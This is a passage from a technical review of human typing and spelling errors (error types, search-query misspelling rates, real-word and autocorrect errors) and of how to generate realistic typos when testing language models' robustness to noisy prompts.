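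People with Parkinson's disease inserted extra characters about 26 times as often as the young adults and hit wrong keys three to four times as often. Research that Shi and colleagues cite links the group's errors to hand tremors. Typoist came close to the group's substitution rate but produced fewer than half as many insertions, and Shi and colleagues conclude that people with Parkinson's accidentally double-tap far more often than the model predicts. Raising the error rate of a generator fitted to young adults is therefore not enough to represent these users, because their mix of error types also differs.

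### Where errors fall

Few spelling and typing errors occur in the first letter of a word. According to Kukich, first-letter errors made up 1.4% of 568 typing errors in one study, 3.3% of the errors Pollock and Zamora found in scientific text and 7% of those Mitton found in handwritten essays. In Kukich's own study of conversations between deaf people using text telephones, the share was 15%.

Kukich also found that over 63% of the errors in text-telephone conversations were in words of two to four letters, whereas only 9.2% of the misspellings in Pollock and Zamora's data were three or four letters long. The first letter is a quarter of a four-letter word, so first-letter errors should be more common in short words. Of these sources, the text-telephone conversations are the most like messages to a chatbot, but they are more than thirty years old and come from one group of users.

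Essay writers are more likely to misspell longer words. The middle column below gives the share of words of each length that non-native speakers misspelled in TOEFL essays scored 3 out of 5, as reported by Flor and colleagues. The right-hand column gives the shares that would result if every letter carried the same risk of error, calculated from their figure for six-letter words.

| Letters in the word | Misspelled | Expected if every letter were equally risky |
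|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 7 | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| 9 | 10.3% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| 11 | 19.0% | 7.7% |

An eleven-letter word is therefore more than twice as likely to contain an error as we would expect from its extra letters alone. Long words also tend to be rare, and Flor and colleagues found that writers at every level generally misspelled rarer words more often. Their figures don't separate the effect of length from that of rarity, but both patterns suggest that many of these errors are mistakes rather than slips, since slips depend little on whether the writer knows the word.

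Errors also affect the spaces between words. In the text-telephone conversations, 13% of non-word errors joined two words ("ofthe") and 2% split one ("sp ent"). Joined words made up about 3% of the non-word errors by native GRE candidates, 8% by non-native GRE candidates and 5% by non-native TOEFL candidates.

### Errors people fix and errors they leave

Published misspellings, which stand in for residual errors, and errors fixed while typing differ in more than their most common edit operation. Baba and Suzuki also compared where the errors fall and which letters they involve, adjusting for how often each kind could have occurred. For example, they divided the number of missing consonants by the total number of consonants.

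| Feature | Fixed while typing | Published misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| Most common operation | Substitution | Deletion |
| Position | Missing letters mostly at the start of the word; extra and wrong letters at the start and end | Middle of the word |
| Missing letter in a double pair ("tomorow") | About as frequent as other missing letters | Much more frequent |
| Swaps of similar-looking letters ("yoqa" for "yoga") | No special tendency | Common |
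| Vowel swaps ("visable") and consonant swaps ("eazy") | About equally frequent | Mostly vowel swaps |

Baba and Suzuki explain the pattern by what people notice. Readers remember the beginnings and ends of words best, so an error there stands out, while a missing "r" in the middle of "tomorrow" hardly changes how the word looks. If they are right, the share of first-letter errors in submitted text is low because people notice and fix them, so it understates how often people mistype first letters.

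A writer who believes "visable" is correct has no reason to press backspace, however carefully she rereads it, so mistakes are mostly missing from the logs. The lists favour mistakes over slips because they contain misspellings that many people make in the same form. Pollock and Zamora found that, apart from a few such as "teh", most misspellings rarely recur, so a list of common ones leaves out many slips. These selection effects make corrected and residual errors look more different than they really are.

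Copying tasks, in which people should rarely be mistaken about spelling, offer a partial check on the idea that people catch wrong letters more easily than missing ones. Among the young adults who could not correct anything, 88% of errors were substitutions and 4% were deletions. In the phone records, where people could use backspace, 47% were substitutions and 25% were deletions. This pattern fits the idea, though the comparison is between different people and the group of young adults was tiny. Substitutions were still the most common error in the submitted text, so deletions may lead the published lists mainly because writers often think a word is spelled without one of its letters.

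A test of how well a model tolerates errors in submitted text therefore needs mistakes as well as slips, and most of the slips should fall inside words. A test of a system that reads text as people type it, such as one that suggests completions, also needs the errors that people would later have fixed.

### How a uniform random generator differs

The simplest generator makes each choice at random, with all options equally likely. Soo and Frieder used such programs to misspell lists of names, choosing positions and letters at random, so two insertions could turn "jason" into "jXasonL". The table compares the human profile with a generator that picks a word, one of the four operations, a position and a letter, each with equal probability. The generator's figures are calculated for lower-case English letters on a QWERTY keyboard.

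| Feature | People | Uniform random generator |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words with a single edit | 69% to 94% | 100% |
| Transpositions | About 2% of errors in the phone records | 25% |
| Substitutions that use a neighbouring key | 58%, for 14 typists copying articles | About 17% |
| Errors in the first letter | 1.4% to 15%, depending on the text | 12.5% in an eight-letter word, 25% in a four-letter word |
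| Choice of word | In essays, long and rare words more often | Every word equally often |
| Wrong vowels replaced by another vowel | Very common on lists of misspellings | 16% of substituted vowels |
| Joined or split words | 3% to 15% of non-word errors | None, if the program edits only letters |

Deletions and transpositions add no new letters to a word, so even a program that makes them at random produces believable errors, though it makes far more transpositions than people do. Most strings that no person would type come from insertions and substitutions, because the program can pick any letter.

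The eight-letter word "separate" has 441 possible single edits. The last column marks the ones people could plausibly make, judging by the patterns above rather than by counts of observed errors.

| Operation | Possible strings | Plausible strings |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 8: eparate, sparate, searate, seprate, sepaate, separte, separae, separat | All 8, although writers would probably notice and fix "eparate" |
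| Transposition | 7: esparate, spearate, seaprate, sepraate, sepaarte, separtae, separaet | All 7, although writers would probably fix "esparate" |
| Substitution | 200: any of 25 other letters in each position | 36: 32 with a neighbouring key ("sepatate") and 4 with another vowel for the first "a" ("seperate", "sepirate", "seporate", "sepurate") |
| Insertion | 226: any letter in any of nine places, without duplicates | 67: 8 with a letter typed twice ("sepparate") and 59 with a neighbouring key caught as well ("separatre") |

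About a quarter of the possible strings (118 of 441) are plausible, and some are much more likely than others. The familiar misspelling of "separate" is "seperate", but the uniform generator produces it only once in 800 attempts on this word. A generator that substitutes only neighbouring keys never produces it, because "e" is not next to "a" on the keyboard.

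## Setting the error rate: how often search queries and chatbot prompts contain misspellings

A tester who knows what human errors look like must still decide how many to insert. The closest published figures come from search engines, whose users, like chatbot users, type short requests that no editor corrects.

### Rates in search queries

Cucerzan and Brill, in *Spelling correction as an iterative process* (2004), estimated that roughly 10 to 15% of search engine queries contain errors. They added that queries average fewer than three words and contain more errors, and worse ones, than text typed in a word processor. Microsoft's February 2021 blog post *Speller100*, about a spelling corrector for over 100 languages, reports that about 15% of Bing queries are misspelled.

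Cucerzan and Brill also worked at Microsoft, so the two figures may not be independent. Neither figure is reported with an explanation of how the misspellings were counted. Someone may have labelled a random sample by hand, or counted how often a spelling corrector proposed a change. The second method would leave out errors the corrector missed and include correct queries it wrongly changed.

Misspelled queries are hard to identify. New names such as "shrek" and "nsync" keep becoming popular, and a dictionary would treat them as errors. "Golf war" consists of two valid words but probably stands for "gulf war". Popularity is not a reliable guide either, since Cucerzan and Brill found that the misspelling "britny spears" was a much more common query than the correctly spelled "bayesian nets".

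The rate also depends on whether repeated queries count once or every time. Cucerzan and Brill list 18 spellings of Albert Einstein's name from a query log. The correct one occurred 4,834 times and the other 17 occurred 793 times in total, so about 14% of these searches were misspelled, if we treat every variant as an error. If each distinct spelling counts once, the rate is 94%. Rare queries probably contain more misspellings than popular ones, since most misspelled versions of a query are rare. Nobody seems to have published a rate for rare queries alone.

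The highest figure is from Wang and colleagues, who reported in 2003 that 26% of words in searches of an academic website were misspelled. *Spelling Correction in the PubMed Search Engine* (Wilbur, Kim and Xie, 2006) cites this rate and contrasts it with a rate below 5% for printed text, but doesn't describe how Wang and colleagues counted. People searching an academic site may type more surnames and technical terms, which are hard to spell. If the errors were counted using a dictionary, many correctly spelled names and terms would also have been marked as errors.

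The 26% is a share of words, while the 10 to 15% is a share of queries, so the difference between the two rates is larger than it appears.

### Converting between queries, words, prompts and characters

Let w be the share of words that contain an error. If every word is equally likely to contain an error, independently of the other words, the share of n-word queries or prompts with at least one error is 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ.

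If 26% of words contain an error, so do about 45% of two-word queries and 60% of three-word queries, which is three to four times the rate on Bing. The formula can also convert a query error rate into a word error rate. If 12% of three-word queries contain an error, then w = 1 − 0.88¹ᐟ³, or about 4%. Cucerzan and Brill's range of 10 to 15% of queries corresponds to 3.5 to 5.3% of words if queries have three words, and 5.1 to 7.8% if they have two.

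A word rate that affects few queries affects most long prompts:

| Words with an error | Three-word queries with an error | 20-word prompts with an error | 50-word prompts with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 18% | 39% |
| 4% | 12% | 56% | 87% |
| 10% | 27% | 88% | 99% |
| 20% | 49% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 40% | 78% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 70% | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The independence assumption is false, because some people make many more errors than others. Suppose half of all users make no errors and the other half misspell 8% of their words. The average is still 4%, and 11% of three-word queries contain an error, almost the same as if everyone misspelled 4% of their words. But only 49% of 50-word prompts contain one, instead of 87%. These two populations look nearly identical in search data, so the data give a rough word error rate for prompts but not the share of prompts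 that contain errors.

The conversion also assumes that people misspell words equally often in queries and in prompts. Prompts contain more short, common words such as "the" and "of", which people rarely misspell, so their rate per word may be lower.

Character error rates also need to be converted to word error rates. If a program changes 5% of characters at random, a five-letter word has a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance of staying intact, so about 23% of such words are damaged. The figure is 14% for three-letter words and 40% for ten-letter words. To damage 4% of five-letter words, the program should change only about 0.8% of characters. A paper that reports "5% noise" without a unit could therefore mean 5% of words, which is close to the rate in search queries, or 5% of characters, which damages several times as many words.

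The copying studies provide a rough check on the search figures. Volunteers left 1.2% of characters wrong on desktop keyboards and 2.3% on phones. If every word had five letters and errors were independent, 6% of words typed on desktops and 11% on phones would contain an error. Real errors sometimes cluster in the same word, which would lower both figures.

### What is known about chatbot prompts

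Several large logs of real prompts are public. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations from people who let researchers record their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected on a website where people could try them. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots made public through share links.

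Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of misspellings in public datasets of chatbot conversations. The closest is from Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026). *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* compares about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M with conversations in which a language model played the user. It reports an "error rate" for the users' messages, measured with LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker. The rate was 9.17 for real users and ranged from 1.98 to 10.77 for simulated users, depending on the model and its instructions.

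The table that contains these figures gives no unit, but they may be average errors per conversation. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu, Yun and colleagues measure the distance between the number of errors in simulated conversations and the number in real ones. For one version of GPT-4o-mini the distance is 7.11, exactly the gap between its rate of 2.06 and the real users' 9.17. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, so LanguageTool found about 6 errors per 100 words if the figures are per conversation, and about 9 if they are per 100 words.

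The unit also affects how realistic the simulated users look. GPT-5.2, playing a generic human user, has a rate of 9.91, slightly above that of real people, but it wrote 659 words per conversation. If the figures are errors per conversation, GPT-5.2 made about 1.5 errors per 100 words, a quarter of the human rate.

The figures of 6 and 9 per 100 words include more than misspellings, because LanguageTool also flags grammar, punctuation and missing capitals, which many people leave out of prompts on purpose. Like other checkers that rely on word lists, it can also flag correct surnames, product names, variable names in code, and slang. Liu, Yun and colleagues checked by hand a language model's labels for users' intentions, feedback and personal details, but not the error counts, so the share of false alarms is unknown. They also chose English conversations with at least four user turns on a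 single task, from 16 subject areas, so even a perfect checker would not have given a rate for all prompts.

False alarms matter so much because most words are spelled correctly. Suppose people misspell 4% of words, and a checker catches 80% of these errors but also flags 3% of correct words. It flags 0.8 × 4% + 0.03 × 96%, or about 6.1% of all words, and almost half of its flags are wrong. Someone who knows the checker's error rates can correct the result:

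w = (f − a) / (s − a)

Here f is the share of all words flagged, a the share of correct words flagged, and s the share of errors caught. With the figures above, the formula gives the true rate of 4%. But if the tester assumes that a is 2%, the estimate rises to 5.2%, and if she assumes 4%, it falls to 2.7%. A value of a measured on news text would be of little use here, because prompts contain more code and slang.

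### How to count errors in prompts

A credible count needs people to read a sample of prompts. It could be done with the existing logs, in five steps.

1. Remove copied prompts. Users paste popular prompts from the web, and one misspelling in such a prompt could count thousands of times. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, dropped every conversation whose first message contained a seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the log. This removed 36% of the English conversations in WildChat and 76% of those in a later, larger release.
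2. Sample people rather than prompts. WildChat includes a scrambled version of each user's internet address, which makes it possible to take one prompt from each of, say, 1,000 addresses. If those prompts average 20 words and people misspell 4% of them, the sample contains about 800 errors. Ten prompts from each of 100 people would contain as many but would depend heavily on a few careless typists.
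3. Mark the words that the user typed. Code, quoted articles and pasted emails should be counted separately. They probably account for much of the text: the average user message in WildChat has 296 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,609, so a few messages must be extremely long. In the conversations chosen by Liu, Yun and colleagues, users wrote only about 21 words per turn.
4. Have two people label each typed word as correct, a non-word error, a real-word error or deliberate shorthand such as "u" for "you", and report how often they agree. They should see the whole conversation, because a later message may show what the user meant.
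5. Publish the word rate, the share of prompts with at least one error, and how many prompts contain one error, two errors and so on. The last of these shows how strongly errors cluster.

WildChat also records each user's browser and preferred languages. The browser usually shows whether someone was typing on a phone, and the language setting roughly indicates who was writing in a second language, so a count of misspellings could separate these groups.

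Both Zhao, Ren and colleagues and Yan, Nguyen and colleagues ran software that removed names from their logs to protect users' privacy. The software would have removed some misspelled names along with the correct ones, so a count from either log will probably understate how often people misspell names, even with better labelling. A chatbot company could avoid this by having staff label prompts internally and publishing only the totals.

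The people in the logs are also not a random sample of chatbot users. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues argue that people who know researchers are recording them, as WildChat's users did, may behave differently. Their own log avoids this problem but contains only conversations that somebody wanted to share, and people may be less willing to share messages full of mistakes.

### Choosing test rates and weighting the results

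Until someone counts the misspellings in chatbot prompts, 4% to 8% of words is a reasonable guess for English, but a weak one because it comes from search engines. Tests of language models use much higher rates. Zhao, Liu and colleagues ran their MulTypo generator at typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70% of words. A 50-word prompt would have 5, 20 or 35 errors at those rates, compared with 2 at a rate of 4%.

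The error rate also depends on whether typos or damaged words are counted. If a program places 70 typos at random among 100 words and can hit the same word more than once, it damages only about 50 words. A tester should count the damaged words in the finished text rather than rely on the program's setting.

Suh and colleagues trained chatbots on conversations with simulated users, and instructed one of the users' characters to type carelessly and make typos in "roughly 1 in 5 words". This is an instruction to a model rather than a measurement, and it is about five times the rate implied by search queries. It could still be realistic for some users, because each simulated user's character was picked at random from a small set. If a quarter of them were careless typists who followed the instruction and the rest typed cleanly, the average would be 5% of words, close to the search-query rate.

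Even a 70% word error rate may be realistic for a few people. The older participants and those with Parkinson's disease in the touchscreen studies made errors on about 21% of keystrokes. If errors are independent, that rate would damage about 70% of five-letter words. Both groups were small and could not correct their errors, so 70% is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

High error rates also make a loss of accuracy detectable with fewer questions. At realistic rates, the loss can be too small to measure. If typos turn 13 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right in a test of 1,000 questions, accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. A model that loses little accuracy at a 70% error rate will almost certainly lose little at 4%, and the wrong answers at high rates show which kinds of question are sensitive to typos.

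A test that includes one fairly low error rate also allows a rough estimate of the loss for ordinary users. In the MMLU experiment by Liu, Yang and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.2 lost 0.08 points per percentage point of typos at a 10% typo rate and 0.07 at a 70% rate, so the loss grew almost in proportion to the rate. If the same holds below 10%, the model would lose about 0.3 points at a 4% rate.

If the loss grows faster than the rate, the average rate is not enough, and the tester has to weight the loss at each rate by the share of prompts that have it. Here is an invented example with prompts of equal length:

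| Words with an error | Share of prompts | Loss at this rate | Share × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5% | 30% | 0.4 points | 0.12 points |
| 20% | 10% | 4.0 points | 0.40 points |

The expected loss is 0.52 points. Applying the average word error rate of 3.5% to every prompt would give a loss of about 0.28 points, assuming that loss is proportional to the error rate up to 5%. This underestimates the loss by almost half because the tenth of prompts with the most errors accounts for most of it. Tests should therefore report results separately for error rates of about 5, 10 and 20%, and treat 40 and 70% as stress tests.

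A count of real prompts would supply the shares in the second column. Without one, a tester can try several plausible values and check whether the decision changes. For example, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B tied on clean MMLU questions, but Qwen was 9.9 points ahead at a typo rate of 10%. If losses are proportional to the typo rate, Qwen would lead by about 2 points at a rate of 2%, 4 points at 4% and 8 points at 8%. A tester can therefore choose between these two models without knowing the true rate, but would need it to estimate the benefit of choosing the better one.

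## Covering errors that produce real words, including autocorrect substitutions

A program that makes one random edit to "separate" almost always produces a non-word. Of the 441 strings one edit away, only "separated" and "separates" are common English words. Short words have more real words one edit away, but for "form" these are still only 6% of the possible strings (at least 14 of 233), including "from", "for", "farm" and "forum".

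Mitton (1996), in *Spellchecking by computer*, reports that a small slip turns only about 0.5% of words into other words, but that as many as 16% of all typing errors may produce words because people mostly type short, common ones. The count of real-word errors also depends on the dictionary. "Wether" (a castrated ram) is a real-word error for "weather" if the dictionary includes it and a non-word error if it doesn't.

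People's typing and spelling errors form real words more often than a program's random character edits do, because people don't choose letters at random. In the school essays Mitton studied, a wrong word was usually another familiar word, as if the writer knew two spellings and picked the wrong one. When pupils misspelled a function word such as "of" or "her", they wrote another function word 80% of the time ("He name was Mrs Williams"). Spell checkers and autocorrect also introduce errors that are usually valid words, because they replace strings with words from a dictionary.

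### The share of errors that are real words

| Text | Errors counted | Real-word errors |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten errors listed by Wing and Baddeley | 1,185 | About 30% |
| Text by dyslexic writers (Pedler and Mitton) | 2,653 | 31% |
| School leavers' essays (Mitton) | About 4,000 | 40% |
| Published, proofread text (Atwell and Elliott) | 50 | 48% |
| Essays by 11- and 12-year-olds (Atwell and Elliott) | 50 | 64% |
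| English by non-native writers (Atwell and Elliott) | 50 | 96% |

The figures for Wing and Baddeley and for Atwell and Elliott come from Kukich. The 96% cannot be typical of non-native writers. Non-native candidates made 18,264 non-word errors in the exam essays described earlier, and if those were only 4% of the total, the average essay would have contained more than 150 errors. Atwell and Elliott probably also counted grammatical errors, such as wrong verb forms, that a spelling study would leave out.

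The dyslexic text is the most useful of these sources for a tester. *A large list of confusion sets for spellchecking* (Pedler and Mitton, 2010) describes a corpus of about 21,500 words from bulletin boards, student essays and other writing. Pedler's thesis, *Computer Correction of Real-word Spelling Errors in Dyslexic Text* (2007), gives an earlier breakdown by source. The rates below are calculated from its counts.

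| Source | Non-word errors per 100 words | Real-word errors per 100 words | Real-word share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework by Pedler's daughter, saved before spell-checking | 21.0 | 4.5 | 16% |
| Coursework by the same writer, four or five years later | 2.7 | 7.0 | 57% |
| Typing experiment without a spell checker | 12.4 | 5.6 | 30% |
| One student's undergraduate essays | 6.6 | 2.0 | 23% |
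| Bulletin boards and mailing lists | 6.1 | 4.2 | 38% |

The daughter's non-word errors almost disappeared, while her real-word errors became slightly more frequent. A spell checker that removes non-words and sometimes replaces them with the wrong word would have this effect. But she was also older and a better speller by then, and the two samples contain only 44 and 51 real-word errors. Such a spell checker should also raise the share of errors that are real words, yet that share is lower in the undergraduate essays than in the typing experiment, where people had no checker. Pedler thinks the essays had almost certainly been through one.

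Using a spell checker could greatly increase the share of remaining errors that are real words. Of 100 errors like those in Mitton's essays, 60 are non-words and 40 are real words. If a writer uses a checker to fix 80% of the non-words and it misses every real-word error, 12 non-words and 40 real words remain, so the real-word share rises from 40% to 77%.

### Five routes to a wrong but valid word

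| Route | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A finger error happens to produce a word | "form" for "from" |
| Confused homophone | The writer picks a word that sounds the same | "there" for "their" |
| Wrong ending | The writer drops or changes an ending | "story" for "stories" |
| Autocorrect or word suggestion | The keyboard inserts a word other than the intended one | "well" for "will", after the user typed "wll" (invented) |
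| Accepted spell-checker suggestion | The writer picks a wrong word from the checker's list | "inedible" for "uninhabitable" |

Pedler and Mitton found 495 distinct pairs of a wrong word and an intended word in their corpus. About 14% were homophones and 20% were wrong endings. Another grouping, which overlaps with these, is the 63% that were a single edit apart, such as a missing "s" at the end of a word. A generator limited to single edits would miss the rest, which is over a third of the pairs. More than half of the errors differed from the intended word at or near its end, so a program that spreads its edits evenly over a word also fails to match where the errors occur. Mitton (1987), in *Spelling checkers, spelling correctors and the misspellings of poor spellers*, adds that some real-word errors come from wrongly splitting words, as when "myself" becomes "my self".

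Spell-checker errors are nicknamed "Cupertinos" because an old version of Microsoft Word had only the hyphenated "co-operation" in its dictionary and offered "Cupertino", the name of a Californian city, as its first suggestion for "cooperation". Official documents consequently contain phrases such as "agreement on bilateral Cupertino". These errors can be far from the intended word in both spelling and meaning, so rules based on edit distance will not generate them reliably.

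### What keystroke data can show about autocorrect

Autocorrect in word processors sometimes changes a non-word to the wrong word without telling the user, as a University of Toronto research summary notes. Shi and colleagues say these errors are especially frequent on mobile devices. The error rate in their phone typing data with autocorrection combines the keyboard's wrong replacements with typing errors it left uncorrected, so it doesn't measure how often autocorrect acts or how often it is wrong.

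Measuring those two rates requires a log of the keys pressed, the text the keyboard inserted and the text the person meant to type. Autocorrect acted wherever the inserted word differs from the keys pressed, and it was wrong wherever the inserted word also differs from the intended one. Copying studies such as the large mobile one supply the intended text. Without the intended text, an analyst could count the replacements that users undo but would miss those they never notice.

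Even an autocorrect system that is usually right can increase the share of errors that are real words. Suppose someone types 1,000 words and misspells 60 of them, all as non-words. Autocorrect replaces 50 of these, 45 correctly and 5 with the wrong word, and also changes 5 correctly typed names into ordinary words. The text now contains 20 errors instead of 60, but half of them are real words. These numbers are invented, and the true proportions will vary between keyboards and users.

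### What a language model has to work with

A non-word such as "reaspn", an example from *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), can reach the model as unusual fragments, which are evidence of an error. When "from" is mistyped as "form", the model receives an ordinary word, and the only evidence of the error is that the word fits badly with those around it.

Mitton describes an early system that relied on this kind of evidence. Given "The thief licked the lock", it compared the probability of the sentence with that of versions containing "kicked", "liked", "picked" and other words one slip away from "licked". Its designers had to choose an expected error rate. With a high rate, the program made many corrections, many of them wrong, while lowering the rate made its corrections nearly always right but caused it to miss many errors. A similar trade-off probably applies to language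 models, since a model that readily reads "licked" as "picked" may also misread unusual sentences meant literally.

Grammar often helps reveal these errors. In 66% of Pedler and Mitton's pairs, the wrong word and the intended word shared no possible part of speech. In another 10%, they had exactly the same possible parts of speech, so only the meaning of the sentence could reveal the error.

Few results from 2025 and 2026 separate real-word errors from other typos, and Sperduti and Moreo note that few papers test large language models on misspellings. In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, on six sets of arithmetic problems. The model averaged 84.3% on clean questions, 77.5% when words had scrambled or altered letters, and 72.2% when homophones replaced words, such as "bee" for "be". It scored lower with homophones than with scrambled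 or altered letters on all six sets.

It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the type of error. A language model wrote the errors, and its instructions did not fix how many words to change, so the homophone questions may contain more changes. Mu and colleagues also report 79.0% on the homophone questions when the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. They compare this with the score on the clean questions from a prompt without such examples, so part of the recovery may come from better arithmetic rather than better reading. On one of the six sets, the score with homophones and worked examples (92.7%) is higher than the clean score without them (90.5%).

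*perturber* (Tran, 2026), a paper about a tool for altering prompts, previews an unfinished study on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Tran swapped easily confused words in the questions and left the answer options alone. About fifty answers changed on each model, but accuracy barely changed because the swaps corrected some wrong answers while making some right ones wrong. In at least one case, an answer changed from right to wrong even though the number of tokens stayed the same.

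Some of those fifty answers might have changed after any edit, however trivial. Tran also shows that doubling a space, which leaves every word intact, can turn a right answer wrong. To isolate the effect of real-word errors, a test therefore needs a control with harmless edits to the same questions.

### When the original answer is still right

Two invented prompts show how a real-word error can leave the correct answer alone or change it.

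| What the user meant | What the user sent | Original answer | Answer to the prompt as sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry costs £8, but under-fives get in free. How much do two adults and a three-year-old pay? | Entry costs £8, but under-fives get in fee. How much do two adults and a three-year-old pay? | £16 | £16, since "but" and the grammar point to "free" |
| The bus costs £8 each way. How much will I pay to go to Leeds and back today? | The bus costs £8 each day. How much will I pay to go to Leeds and back today? | £16 | £8, since the sentence makes sense as it stands |

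*Brittlebench* (2026) measures how sensitive models are to changes in prompts. It treats an altered question as equivalent to the original if the expected answer stays the same and the change does not remove or alter information needed to answer. In its validation study, human and model judges checked the four kinds of word-level change most likely to affect meaning, including typos.

A judge who sees both the original and the altered prompt already knows what the writer meant and may accept the pair too readily. A stricter check is to show people only the altered prompt and ask them to answer it. If most of them give the answer to the original prompt, the item can stay in a comparison of models.

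How to treat the other items depends on the purpose of the test. An estimate of how much typos harm users should count "£8" as an error, because the person going to Leeds still needs the answer "£16". But a model that answers "£8" has read the prompt correctly, so marking it wrong would distort a ranking of models.

### Building a test

A confusion set is a word together with the words that people may have meant when they wrote it. Spelling correction researchers typically used about 20 such sets. Pedler and Mitton built almost 6,000, three-quarters of which contain only one alternative. They compared every word in a dictionary with every other, using an edit distance that adds less for likely mistakes, and then added and removed pairs by program and by hand.

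The list makes a good start for a generator, but it needs three changes:

1. Reverse the direction. The sets lead from a written word to the intended one, whereas a generator starts with the intended word. The two directions are not equally common. Dyslexic writers wrote "form" for "from" 20 times and "from" for "form" 3 times. "Collage" for "college" occurred 9 times and the reverse never did. A generator that swaps both ways equally often would make too many rare errors.
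2. Add the missing errors. The list contains the right pair for only 58% of the errors in the corpus. Many of the rest are wrong endings, which a program can make by removing "-s", "-ed" or "-ing", or confusions between short words such as "the" and "they".
3. Let errors cluster. A quarter of the real-word errors had another error within two words, which leaves less reliable context for working out what the writer meant. Inserting one error per sentence makes the task too easy for users like these.

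To produce autocorrect errors, a tester can replay recordings of uncorrected typing on a phone with autocorrection on, then save the resulting text and compare it with the intended text. The recordings could be the touchscreen data from people who were not allowed to fix anything, or could come from volunteers retyping benchmark questions. The phone should start without a personal dictionary, and the report should name the keyboard, its version and its language setting.

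Replaying recorded taps through autocorrect omits the user's reactions. People notice and undo some wrong replacements, so the replayed text will probably contain too many of them. On the other hand, Shi and colleagues cite evidence that people type faster when autocorrect works well and they care less about errors, so people recorded without autocorrect may have typed more carefully than they would with it.

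Errors mined from real text avoid these problems, but there are few of them. Pedler and Mitton's corpus has 833 real-word errors in 675 sentences, each marked with the intended word, and Zesch's Wikipedia data adds a few hundred from more practised writers. Neither dataset includes questions and answers, but a tester can still have a model process both versions of a sentence, for example by translating them, and compare the outputs. The tester can also put the word pairs into an error table for use with an existing benchmark. Wikipedia's lists of misspellings can't supply more real-word errors, since Pedler found that they contain only non-words.

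Because the share of real-word errors in chatbot prompts is uncertain, robustness tests should treat real-word and non-word errors as separate conditions. Suppose that, at the same error rate, a model loses 1 point to non-word errors and 3 points to real-word errors. If losses are additive, its expected loss is 1.3 points when 15% of users' errors are real words and 2.2 points when 60% are.

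## Generating typos by rule: random edits, keyboard layouts and simulated typists

A program can add typos to clean text by following rules, without any collection of real errors. The rules range from picking letters at random to simulating a person's eyes, fingers and memory.

### The basic procedure and its free choices

Nearly every rule-based generator works through the same steps, and each step involves a choice:

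1. Decide which words the program may edit. Many testers exclude numbers, since changing "15" to "16" also changes the correct answer.
2. Decide how many errors to make. The program can damage a fixed share of words, or give every character the same probability of an error.
3. Pick the words, either with equal probability or with more weight on some of them.
4. Decide how many edits each chosen word gets.
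5. Pick a position in the word.
6. Pick an edit operation.
7. For an insertion or substitution, pick the new letter.
8. Check the result. Swapping the two "t"s in "letter" changes nothing, and a second edit can undo the first.

General testing toolkits such as TextFlint and CheckList include simple typo generators. The uniform random generator from the earlier comparison with human errors gives every option the same probability in steps 3, 5, 6 and 7, so it treats someone reaching for "a" as equally likely to hit "p" or "s". Keyboard-adjacent substitution changes only step 7, by limiting the new letter to nearby keys. It treats every wrong letter as the result of a finger landing slightly off target.

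Step 4 is easy to overlook, but it strongly affects the results. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of words with an error, from 6% to 100%, and the number of edits per word, from one to three. Making three edits per word in 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as making one edit per word in 50%. The totals are similar, at 60 and 50 edits per 100 words, so most of the difference comes from concentrating the edits in fewer words. A word with one wrong letter is usually still readable in context, but a word with three may not be.

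In the same experiment, which used two models and three benchmarks, accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of words contained an error. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it fell by 30 to 40 points when every word contained one. If other models behave the same way, the 4% to 8% misspelling rate suggested by search queries would barely reduce accuracy. But about a fifth of the misspellings in the exam essays were two or more edits from the intended word, and those probably reduce accuracy more.

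### Neighbouring keys and random letters

Hu and colleagues built HIVE, a set of perturbations that imitates typed and dictated input. They ran it on five small open models and six benchmarks of maths, coding and multiple-choice questions, with up to 200 questions from each benchmark. Six of the perturbations concern the keyboard. The program applies each to a fixed share of words and leaves numbers unchanged. The relative drops below are averages over the six benchmarks, and the examples are invented.

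| Perturbation | "the question" becomes | Relative drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random letter replaces the right one | the queskion | 5.9% |
| Neighbouring key replaces the right one | the quesrion | 5.0% |
| Two adjacent letters swapped | the quesiton | 2.8% |
| Neighbouring key struck as well | the questrion | 2.1% |
| Letter doubled | the questtion | 1.4% |
| Space missed | thequestion | 0.9% |

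The top two rows isolate the effect of the keyboard, because the program changes the same number of letters in both and only the choice of letter differs. Neighbouring keys lowered scores by 3.07 percentage points and random letters by 3.61. The difference of about half a point is barely statistically significant, and the 25 comparisons behind it aren't fully independent because they involve only five models. On one of the maths benchmarks, neighbouring keys lowered scores slightly more than random letters did. Scoring the same clean questions twice changed 7.5% of the answers, because the software doesn't produce the same output every time.

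The type of edit matters more than the choice of letter. The four mildest perturbations keep every original letter, while the two worst replace one. Hu and colleagues explain this by the share of the question's original tokens that remain after the edit. Across their perturbations, including the spoken ones, that share correlated at 0.79 with the change in accuracy. An extra letter often leaves most of a word's tokens intact, although any edit in the middle of a word can break them.

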